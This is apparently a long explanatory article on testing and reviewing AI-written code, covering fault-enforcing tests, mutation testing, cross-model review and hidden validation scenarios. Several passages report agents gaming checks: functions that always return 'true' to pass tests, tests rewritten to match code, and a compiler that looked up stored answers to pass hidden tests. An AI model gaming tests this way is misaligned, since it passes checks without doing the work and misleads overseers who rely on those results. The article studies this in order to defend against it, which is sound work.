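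If current models behave the same way, a team that gives Claude's faulty code to GPT could end up with more copied mistakes than if Claude had tested its own. But the models were from 2024 or earlier, and results varied a lot around the average. On HumanEval, for example, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 16.1 points with its own faulty code and rose by 6.6 points with faulty code from elsewhere. The experiment doesn't explain the pattern, and a smaller drop in accuracy isn't the same as finding more bugs. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a test writer from another model family can safely read the implementation.

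A different model might still help by choosing different test inputs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) argues that AI-written tests concentrate on the kinds of mistakes that AI models make, a problem it calls the "homogenization trap." In its analysis, errors in AI-written programs were much more alike than errors in human-written programs. Tests made mainly from AI-generated data often missed the human bugs, including logical flaws and integer overflows (numbers too large for their allotted storage).

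Tests aimed at AI-like errors are less of a problem for a team whose code comes entirely from AI than for one whose codebase is edited by both people and models. The comparison is between AI and human errors, so it doesn't show how well tests written by one model family catch another family's bugs.

### Tests that protect a fault

A copied bug can do more harm later, when somebody tries to fix it. If a developer corrects the delivery rule to `total >= 50`, the test that requires a charge on a $50 order will fail. The developer then has to work out whether the correction broke something or the test was wrong. A coding agent that aims to make every test pass might put the bug back.

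*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studied how often this happens. Regression tests check that a change hasn't broken behavior that worked before. The researchers took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They deliberately introduced small errors into the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but some AI-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change, the faulty code from after it and the differences between the two. The model had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

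The researchers ran every test on both the faulty code and the original, which they treated as correct.

| Type of test | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

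Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the injected error reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a function crashed when called with its default settings. The generated test required the default call to raise an error. A person reading the test would probably find it strange, but it passed and covered the changed lines.

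Part of the imbalance arises because many test-generation tools accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and repair or discard the rest. If the code is faulty, an accepted test can only be weak or fault-enforcing, because a test that reveals the fault has to fail. The few fault-revealing tests in the table were still failing when the model ran out of turns. A standard tool would have discarded them, but these researchers kept and examined them. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible bug in the program.

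The researchers next followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, putting the same fault into each new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others were dropped from the count because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect the fault. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

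Some of this persistence follows from the study's design. The researchers reinserted each fault as long as the surrounding code allowed it, and a test's result shouldn't change if nobody touches the code it checks. In a real project, a user might have complained about the bug and prompted a fix. The study shows that ordinary development rarely exposes a wrong test by accident, but it doesn't show that the bugs would have lasted.

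Faults also built up in a deliberately harsh simulation, where the researchers added faults and their tests as the project's history advanced, until a codebase held up to 24 faults at once. At the end, the tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them.

The injected errors were simple changes to operators, constants and return values, and some were less realistic than a builder's own mistakes. The study also used only one small model, which had no written specification. A model that had the pull request's description might have written tests that enforced fewer of the faults, although Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that the description alone would have been safer than the description and code together.

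### Mutation testing and the test-improvement pass

The test-improvement pass usually starts from a suite that already passes, and the improver needs to know the suite's weaknesses. Line coverage can't show these, so many teams and researchers use mutation testing, which revealed the untested 25% boundary in the discount filter. Each mutant is a copy of the code with a small deliberate change. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and a mutant that survives points to behavior the tests don't check.

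*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how well models do this job. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five initial test suites for each of four Python modules. For each suite, a mutation tool listed the surviving mutants and showed the change each one made. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 then each started from the same suite and survivors, and wrote additional tests to kill those mutants in up to four rounds.

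Claude's additional tests killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. The average ranged from half to 99% across modules. So a model can improve its own test suite considerably when a tool shows it what the suite misses.

GPT did better than Claude by an average of 17.8 percentage points (interval 3.9 to 34.7). Across all 20 starting suites, GPT killed 523 mutants and Claude 457. But 39 of those 66 extra kills came from a single run, in which the software rejected Claude's first reply for its format and its second for reaching the 32,000-token limit. Without that run, the average gap falls to 12.9 points.

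One module gives stronger evidence of a real difference. Each suite left ten surviving mutants there. Claude killed five of them in every run, even when the software accepted all its replies, while GPT killed all ten in four runs out of five. GPT's tests cost $2.01 in total and Claude's cost $11.14, mostly because Claude wrote 6.7 times as much.

An earlier experiment by Otterson shows how easily a comparison between models can go wrong. GPT seemed to have an overwhelming advantage, with a p-value that had 65 zeros after the decimal point. Almost all of the difference arose because the software silently cut off Claude's longer replies at an output limit and counted them as failures. After Otterson corrected the software and reran the affected cases, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

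These results support a separate pass to improve the tests and give modest support for using another model to do it. But they count the mutants that tests catch, and a mutant is a change to code that the experiment assumes is correct. Results differ when the code is already wrong.

Return to the builder that wrote `total > 50`, and suppose the suite tests only orders of $20 and $80. The mutation tool changes `>` to `>=`, which happens to produce the correct program. The tool doesn't know that. It reports a surviving mutant, and the improver needs a test that passes on the current code and fails on the mutant. An order of $50 separates the two, and there are two tests the improver could write:

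- A test that requires a delivery charge passes on the current code and fails on the mutant, so it counts as a kill.
- A test that requires free delivery fails on the current code, so the tool discards it.

The procedure keeps the wrong test and discards the right one, and the suite's mutation score goes up. Mutation testing can show that a suite detects changes in the program's behavior at $50, but it can't show which answer is correct there, because it uses the program's own output as the expected answer.

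Otterson's software likewise required each new test to pass twice on the original code. In the first experiment, it removed 19 tests that failed. This rule makes sense for established code that people have reason to trust. In a program that another model has just written, each failure might be a bug, so the improver should check it against the specification before deleting the test.

This helps explain why Hamidi and colleagues found that suites chosen for their mutation score detected hardly more faults than suites chosen for coverage. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) recommends judging suites by mutation testing or by the bugs they catch, not by coverage alone. A mutation score is more informative than coverage, since a test that runs a line without checking anything can't kill most mutants. But a team that targets only this score may favor tests that fail when someone fixes an existing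 bug.

### Inputs from the code, answers from the specification

A test writer that never sees the code can miss special cases in it. For example, the builder may have added a separate calculation for orders paid with gift cards, and a test writer given only the delivery rule has no reason to test such an order. The code also shows the functions' names and the inputs they accept, but a list of interfaces can provide those without the rest of the code.

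The experiments support this. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though their inputs often triggered the fewest. Seeing the code helped the models choose inputs that would trigger a fault, but it also led them to write the wrong expected values.

Huang and colleagues found that a model's tests caught more bugs when it saw correct code and fewer when it saw faulty code. They measured the share of a set of faulty programs that the tests caught, averaged over three benchmarks. Tests written from the description alone caught 69%. When the model also saw a correct program, its tests caught 78%, and when it instead saw the faulty program it was meant to test, they caught 63%. With only the faulty program and no description, they caught 42%. A model writing tests doesn't know in advance whether the code it sees is correct.

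A team can decide partly by what the tests are for. Huang and colleagues conclude that showing the code suits mature software, where tests are meant to keep future changes from breaking it, and carries more risk early in development, when the code still contains many errors. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* recommends having a model write tests when a developer has just confirmed and fixed a bug, because the model can then read the corrected code, the change and a description of what went wrong. The paper advises against replacing human-written tests, because they contain knowledge about the intended behavior that a model can't infer from source code.

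For new code, a compromise is to take the inputs from the code and the expected results from the specification. One session reads the implementation and lists inputs worth trying, such as a $50 order or a purchase with a gift card, without stating any results. A second session gets those inputs, the interface and the specification, and works out the expected results without seeing the code. The team runs the combined tests and investigates every mismatch. Sion and April's two-phase procedure has a similar aim, since its test writer decides its first expected results before reading the implementation.

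Hamidi and colleagues tried a version of this by taking tests that triggered a fault, keeping the inputs, and having a model write new assertions from the task description with the code hidden. Among the suites chosen for mutation score, fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The best result was for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0% to 28.6%. In one of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it fell from 2.7% to zero.

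This is a modest gain under favorable conditions. The researchers knew which inputs triggered a fault because they had a correct program to compare against, which a development team wouldn't have. Oddly, detection did not change at all for the suites chosen by statement or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues explain that the method changed only the assertions, but it also changed only the assertions in the mutation suites, and assertions determine whether a test detects a fault. The average gain may therefore be a poor guide to what the method can do.

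Hiding the code also produces false alarms. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, about 28% of the tests that models wrote from the description alone failed on a correct program. *Consistency Meets Verification* cites earlier work in which the share of AI-written unit tests that were invalid was often 34% to 62%. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a team that treats every failing test as a possible bug will still spend some time on bad tests.

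*Consistency Meets Verification* tries to filter out bad tests without a correct program to check them against. In its method, a model questions and revises its own tests, runs them on several candidate programs, and keeps the tests that the candidates' results support. This should remove many isolated errors. It can also remove a correct test if most candidates share a mistake, such as the circle bug that appeared in a third of the AI-written interceptor programs. A test that every candidate fails may be the most valuable one in the suite, so somebody should compare it with the specification before discarding it.

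## Does a reviewer from another model family find bugs the first model misses?

Tests can't catch everything, so many teams also have a model read the code and report bugs. A reviewer from another model family will usually find some bugs the first reviewer missed, but it should be judged on whether it finds more than a second run of the first reviewer would. The reports also need to improve the program, and some reviewers break working code when they try to fix supposed bugs.

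### Nine hundred reviews of the same errors

Song made this comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which reuses the 30 artifacts, the 150 planted errors and the four sets of Claude reviews from Cross-Context Review. Song added 540 reviews by three outside models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed every artifact three times with the original request and three times without it. Together with the Claude reviews, that makes ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song left out 14 of the outside sessions, which crashed or returned unreadable output.

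No outside model working alone was significantly better or worse than a fresh Claude session. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for Claude, 27% to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% to 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Pairs of reviews differed more. In the table, every reviewer started in a fresh session and saw only the artifact. The last two rows leave out one artifact because a GPT session failed on it.

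| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Claude reviews is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after adjusting for three comparisons), but its lead of about four points over two GPT reviews is not (p = 0.18). A single GPT review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. A team using Claude twice could have gained most of the 14 points by switching to GPT for both reviews.

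The results also depend heavily on which runs are paired. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the pairs in the table use the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair found more errors than the best Claude pair, though these combinations reuse the same few runs.

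### What the second model adds

Song measures how alike two reviews are by dividing the number of errors that both found by the number that at least one found. Two fresh Claude reviews had an average overlap of 52%, and two GPT reviews 59%. The overlap fell to 46% between Claude and GPT, and to 37% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fresh Claude review and one from the original conversation overlapped by 60%, so changing only the session did not lower the overlap.

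Counting the new errors a second reviewer finds is more informative than measuring its overlap with the first. If one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds only 20 of those, their overlap is just 33%, but the second reviewer has added nothing. In the runs behind the table, the first Claude review missed 94 errors. A second Claude review found eight of those, and the GPT review found 29.

Claude and GPT still both missed 65 of the 150 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 together (94/150 × 86/150 × 150). The covariance between their misses was therefore positive, as it was for most pairs in the worked example with checkers A to E. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer found only two more errors, which raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

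The outside models did best on the tutorials, where all six outside conditions had a higher F1 than all four Claude conditions. GPT reached 42.1% and a fresh Claude session 24.5%. On the Python functions, Claude scored higher than GPT, with 40.7% against 37.2%. GPT found slightly more of the errors in the code (40.0% against 36.7%), but more of its reports matched no planted error. Song suggests that Claude may understand the patterns in its own code better than an outside model does. With only ten functions and 50 errors, the reversal could also be chance, and Song did not test it.

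Some of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge. Of 1,995 reports that matched no planted error, Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 to the reviewer's training. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool familiar to Claude did not exist. A builder should check the documentation before acting on such a report.

The experiment's design limits what these numbers can show. Claude planted the errors itself, in separate sessions, so it presumably knew they were errors. A Claude reviewer seems most likely to miss bugs that Claude doesn't recognize as bugs, and the experiment contains none of those by design, so it may understate the value of a reviewer from another family. The scoring software could also credit a report that named the right line but described the wrong problem, and nobody checked its matches by hand. GPT-5.4 differs from the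 other reviewers in strength as well as family. When Song repeated the comparison on published data about mistakes in other models' answers, a mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more than two same-model reviews, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

### Searches for real bugs

Experiments with real bugs also suggest that mixing models helps a little. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had ten models look for 95 publicly cataloged security vulnerabilities that AI systems had discovered earlier. Four passes by the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of them. One pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average.

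The gain is small, but it is hard to attribute to stronger reviewers, because the mixed group replaces three passes by the best model with passes by models that do worse when repeated, and it still does better. Mixing models also saved money. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the four passes by GPT-5.6 Luna cost $128. These totals exclude false alarms, which someone would have to investigate.

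Repeating a model helped here too, with three extra passes adding 12 to 20 vulnerabilities for each model. A single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four passes. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), two models searched for ways to corrupt memory from code that the Rust language treats as safe. One found 25 previously unpublished defects and the other 26, with 18 in common. The first model found only ten of its 25 defects in all three of its audits. A developer who ran each model once could mistake this variation between runs for a difference between model families.

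*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that adding a second model made reviews worse overall. It combined the findings of Claude Haiku 4.5 with those of one other model on 150 code samples. F1 fell because the models mostly found the same bugs and the second one added its own false alarms. None of the five models in the study found anything in 19 of the samples. The combination kept every finding from either model, so it might have done better if someone had checked the findings first.

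### Claude and GPT review each other's programs

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a review improves the finished program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote Python solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks with hidden tests. Each model then reviewed every solution, including its own. Each review was a new call that contained the problem and the draft. The reviewer could not run code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

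| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| GPT | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT | GPT | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 | 68 s |
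| GPT | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Both kinds of review significantly improved GPT's programs. Claude's review of its own drafts made no difference overall, and GPT's review of Claude's drafts made them significantly worse (p = 0.046 after adjustment). GPT repaired as many of Claude's failing drafts as Claude did, but the results got worse because it also broke working programs (regressions). In one regression, GPT replaced a correct method of tracking a running median with one that failed the hidden tests.

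A reviewer's effect depends on how good the drafts already are. Let q be the share of drafts that pass before review, f the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and g the share of passing drafts that it breaks. The change in the pass rate is

(1 − q)f − qg.

The review helps only if f/g, the reviewer's rate of fixing divided by its rate of breaking, is greater than q/(1 − q), the ratio of passing drafts to failing ones. For Claude's drafts, that threshold is 106/10, or 10.6. GPT fixed 30% of the failing drafts and broke 12.3% of the passing ones, a ratio of 2.4. For GPT's own drafts, the threshold is 83/33, or 2.5, and both reviewers exceeded it, GPT with a ratio of 8.8 and Claude with 13.1. The threshold would rise to 49 if 98% of a writer's drafts passed, so as models get better at writing programs, a reviewer with permission to change them has to become much more careful to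 avoid doing more harm than good.

For these two models, the best choice was to let Claude write and skip the review. Claude alone passed more tasks than GPT with a Claude reviewer, at about half the cost. If GPT has to write, Claude is the more accurate reviewer, but GPT is cheaper, at about $0.95 per additional task passed compared with about $1.40 for Claude. A team that alternated the roles would have GPT review Claude's code on every other feature, which is the harmful order.

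The gains for GPT's drafts may partly reflect how the experiment scored them. At least one of Claude's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading a program. A real coding agent would have found this problem by running its program. Xiang and colleagues examined a few cases and don't report how many of the other fixes only removed formatting marks. Both companies have since released stronger models, so a team should check which of its current models writes better code before assigning the roles.

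### Difference, strength or strictness

Claude was better than GPT at these problems, which could explain its success with GPT's drafts even if both models tend to miss the same bugs. If Claude had discarded every GPT draft and written its own solution, it would be expected to pass about 91.4% of the time, slightly more than the 89.7% it achieved as a reviewer. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the largest gains came from a stronger model repairing a weaker model's code.

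The two mixed-family orders passed 200 of 232 tasks and the two same-model orders passed 204, so mixing families did not in itself improve the average result. The mixed orders fixed more failing drafts (29 against 24), but they also broke twice as many passing ones (18 against 9).

The fixes alone can be examined more closely. Let m(w, r) be the share of writer w's failing drafts that reviewer r leaves unfixed, with C for Claude and G for GPT. A measure of the family effect is

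D = [m(C, C) − m(C, G)] − [m(G, C) − m(G, G)].

The first bracket is how much worse Claude does than GPT on Claude's bugs, and the second is the same difference on GPT's bugs. D is zero if one reviewer is better by the same amount on both sets of bugs, and positive if each reviewer has trouble with its own family's bugs. In this experiment D is (0.70 − 0.70) − (0.21 − 0.36), or 0.15, which favors the diversity explanation. But Claude had only ten failing drafts, and D would be negative if Claude had repaired two more of them.

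Stronger evidence for diversity comes from outside programming. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The full study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. It scores a checker by

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

The same checkers judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The gain is how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the full set. If a model answers 70% of problems correctly, and 80% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 10 points. Gains were largest when models checked answers from other families and smallest when they checked their own. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept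 wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

The checker's general strength can't explain that pattern, because all three comparisons use the same checker. The answers it judged did differ, and a weak model's answers leave more room for improvement. But Lu and colleagues also found that the gain from checking across families shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar in wording and content. They suggest that strong models also gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, and Llama 3 models in only 1% to 2%. Claude's second look at its own programs may have achieved nothing for the same reason.

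A reviewer may also find more bugs because it is stricter. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a review system that normally requires the writer and reviewer to come from different companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each one eight times and blocked 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once. A stronger Claude model blocked 3.6% of the faulty programs and 3.3% of the correct ones.

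The other family's apparent advantage depends on counting only blocking warnings. When minor warnings also count, the Claude model flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, while GPT flagged 34.5% and 19.3%. Claude had raised concerns about many more of the faulty programs than it blocked, but had rated those concerns as minor. The two models also ran with different randomness settings, which affects how much eight readings can add. One extra sentence in GPT's instructions was enough to make it stricter. The sentence told it to look for behavior that the visible tests don't cover, and raised the share of faulty programs it blocked by 30.9 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 20.7.

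Dong found a larger advantage for GPT on scientific code. With the task description focused on the step under review, GPT flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewing its own code, flagged about 26% and 18%. GPT's two rates are much further apart, so it wasn't just stricter. However, it may well have been the stronger model.

Review tools show no obvious leniency toward their own product's work in public code repositories. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that three of four review bots left more comments on changes written by the same product than on changes by others. GitHub Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on the rest. But the distributions overlapped heavily, and a comment count doesn't show whether the bots found more bugs.

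To separate the three explanations, researchers could have Claude, GPT and Gemini write programs from the same specifications, then have fresh reviewers from all three families review every program. They would adjust the instructions until each reviewer flagged the same share of correct programs, which would remove differences in strictness. They would compare Claude's and GPT's strength as reviewers on Gemini's programs, where neither is judging its own family's work. If Claude then did relatively worse at finding bugs in Claude's programs, and GPT in GPT's, the cause would be family rather than strength.

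An experiment to answer this question would need many programs and several runs of each review. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran review systems three times on each of eight test cases. Two versions with identical first-round instructions found the planted defect in 15 and 20 of their 24 runs. A comparison that appeared significant (p = 0.017) was no longer significant (p = 0.0625) after Kwon accounted for the 24 runs covering only eight cases.

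### Stronger reviewers that can run code

The models in these two main experiments are several months old, and newer ones are better reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 named the bug among its top five comments 47.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, did so 71.9% of the time. Using several agents on each review improved results by up to 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Instructions that encouraged a single agent to explore the project more improved results by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. A team might therefore try a newer model and better instructions before paying for a second reviewer.

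These agents could run the code but rarely did. Claude Opus 5 executed something in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%, and both spent most of their time reading and searching.

Letting a reviewer run tests doesn't guarantee that it will be strict either. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 the same 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the project's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter ones. Each model reviewed the changes at three levels of effort and could write and run its own tests. Every combination of model and effort still approved at least 45% of the wrong changes. False alarms were less common, at two to seven of the 35 correct changes. Some of the approvals may be reasonable, because for 32 of the wrong changes the original request may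 not have required what the stricter test checks.

All three models are from one family, but the results still show what a second model can add. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Both rejected 22 of the same changes, so adding Haiku would catch five more, for about 8% of the price of the Opus review. Repeating Opus might add less. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, no verdict changed. But Claude's results varied widely between runs in Song's experiment, so whether a repeat is worth paying for depends on how much the reviewer's results vary. The change under review mattered far more than the model reviewing it, as Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard and easy cases would predict.

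Giving a reviewer better evidence can help more than choosing one from a different model family. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six older or smaller models reviewed code changes by GPT-5.4. When the reviewers received an organized but unchecked list of possible omissions, they caught more faulty changes but also rejected more correct ones. When they received results from the project's official tests, five of the six caught more faulty changes and rejected fewer correct ones. Two of those five, both made by OpenAI like GPT-5.4, judged all 122 changes correctly. This is a best case, because official test results largely reveal whether a change is correct, and a team reviewing new code won't have them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models reviewed each other's work without such evidence and did little better than chance.

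### Reporting a defect without rewriting the program

Xiang and colleagues required the reviewer to submit a complete program every time, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changes. They suspect this made GPT rewrite Claude's programs too readily, and suggest having the reviewer make that decision first. The rotation goes further by not letting the reviewer edit at all. If a GPT reviewer flagged Claude's running median as wrong, it would have to supply an input that supposedly gives the wrong answer. Claude could run the program on that input, find that the answer was right and leave the code alone.

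This should prevent many regressions, but no experiment has compared the two arrangements using the same models and tasks. The closest test is *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), in which GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each other's fixes for 12 real software issues. The reviewer only reported problems, and the writer decided what to change. In the 40 runs that finished, the reviews broke none of the four working fixes but repaired none of the 36 failing ones. The test conditions were very poor. For nine of the issues, the models saw only the title, so the reviewer could hardly tell what a fix was missing, and replies were tightly limited in length.

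In another experiment, reports from a separate reviewer didn't help much either until a second agent challenged them. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role on 105 LiveCodeBench tasks. The writer passed 77% of them alone, 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two. When a critic questioned the reviewer's report before the writer saw it, the pass rate rose to 87%. That version also allowed several rounds of repair, while the simpler versions allowed only one, so the extra rounds may account for some of the gain.

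The critic could also give in too easily. In one review of a real code change, it raised a genuine bug but backed down when the reviewer dismissed the concern without citing any code. Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions to make both agents cite specific code when they disagreed. F1 on a set of 100 real changes rose from 46% to 53%, compared with just under 50% for a single reviewer. All the agents were the same model, so this improvement came from the new instructions.

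Finding more bugs doesn't guarantee more repairs. In a smaller test by Dong, the extra sentence about untested behavior led the reviewer to flag 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. After one round of revision, the pass rate across all programs, faulty and correct, was 5.4 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.9 to 12.1).

The text of a review can be more useful than its verdict. Of the 290 reviews in which Shen and colleagues' models approved a wrong change, 111 described the defect that the stricter test checks for. The reviewer approved the change anyway, perhaps because the request seemed to allow the behavior. A pipeline that reads only "pass" or "fail" would discard those descriptions. Sending them to the builder or to the person responsible for the requirement would take little effort and would leave the decision to someone who knows what the request meant.

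Rerunning the old tests is not enough to show that a repair is safe, no matter who makes it. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an exploratory trial in which a review step turned eight failing changes into passing ones and two passing changes into failing ones. Those last two still passed every test that had passed before the original change, 40 in one case and 25 in the other, but failed the test for the new behavior that the issue had asked for. A team that lets a model revise working code therefore needs at least one test of the new requirement, and should keep the earlier version until the revised one passes that test.

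## What does black-box validation add, and what can still get through?

A reviewer who reads code can be misled by code that looks right. A black-box validator judges and reports only how the finished program behaves, so it isn't influenced by how the code looks, and it can also catch faults in how functions work together. It can still miss behavior that none of its scenarios reach, and it is unlikely to notice an error in the specification it works from.

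### From specification to scenario

A scenario consists of a starting state, a series of user actions and a result a user could observe. Suppose the shop's specification has three requirements: the 25% filter hides items with smaller discounts, customers can sort the list by price, and orders of $50 or more ship free. The validator writes at least one scenario for each requirement and works out every expected result before opening the shop.

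Black-box validation should also test requirements in combination. A customer might filter for discounts of at least 25%, sort by price and buy two items at $24 and $26. The sorted list should still contain only items discounted by at least 25%, and the $50 order should ship free. This scenario could fail even if each feature passes its own tests, for instance because sorting reloads the list and drops the filter.

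*3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build browser games, follows a similar order. A separate agent writes the acceptance criteria from the specification before any game exists. The tests can't be written until the game is finished, because each builder designs a different interface, but their expected values come only from the specification. Some of these tests call the game's code directly, so the method is not purely black-box.

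Besides pass and fail, the validator needs a third verdict for checks it couldn't complete. Jarmak distinguishes a verifier that didn't run properly from one that ran but judged badly. If the validator's browser crashes, the shop has neither passed nor failed the scenario. *3D GameDev Arena* leaves criteria that couldn't be checked out of the score, which is fair to the builder, but a team about to release the program should treat them as unresolved.

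Black-box validation misses faults that never show on the screen. An online shop that stores passwords as plain text behaves normally until somebody steals them, so validation doesn't replace reading the code.

### Scenarios the builder never sees

The software company StrongDM has a team whose people neither write nor review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the team's agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent can also rewrite a test to match the code if both are in the same codebase. StrongDM therefore often keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase and has a language model judge the results.

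StrongDM measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If each of 20 scenarios runs five times and 93 of the 100 runs look right, satisfaction is 93%. An average like this can hide a serious fault, because five of the seven bad runs could come from one scenario that fails every time.

The software developer Willison compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the agents still try to score well on a stand-in for what users want, and that testing loses value when one model both writes and evaluates the code. McCarthy gives no figures on how many faults the scenarios catch, so StrongDM's account doesn't show how well the method works.

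Hiding scenarios from the builder matters because they are a sample of the situations the program will have to handle. If a program passes 95 of 100 scenarios that the builder never saw, it will probably do about as well on similar new ones. That prediction is much less reliable if the builder could see the scenarios and kept changing the program until it passed those 95.

Once the validator has reported a failure, passing the same scenario therefore doesn't show that the fault is fixed. For example, the filter that divides by the current price wrongly includes an item cut from $100 to $80 among discounts of at least 25%, because it computes exactly 25% instead of 20%. If the validator reports this, Claude could correct the formula, or it could change the filter from "at least 25%" to "more than 25%", which hides the item and passes the same scenario. To tell the two repairs apart, the validator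 needs a new scenario, such as an item cut from $100 to $78. The second repair would still show that item, because the code computes 28.2% for a true discount of 22%.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* hides 30% to 60% of its tests from the builder, including reworded requests and cases exactly on a boundary. In production, when a hidden test fails, it becomes visible and the system rebuilds the agent. A team that works this way has to keep writing new hidden tests, or the builder will eventually have seen them all.

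### How far visible and hidden results diverge

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of single features. Hidden tests combined those features, and the specification told the agents that users would combine them. The gap is

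Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Letting agents work longer didn't reliably close the gap.

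Four programs show how different the causes can be.

| Program | Single-feature tests passed | Hidden tests passed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database by an AI agent | 100% | 35% | Features worked alone but not together |
| C compiler by Codex, early version | 53% | 43% | Real but incomplete |
| C compiler by Codex, final version | 97% | 0% | It looked up stored answers |
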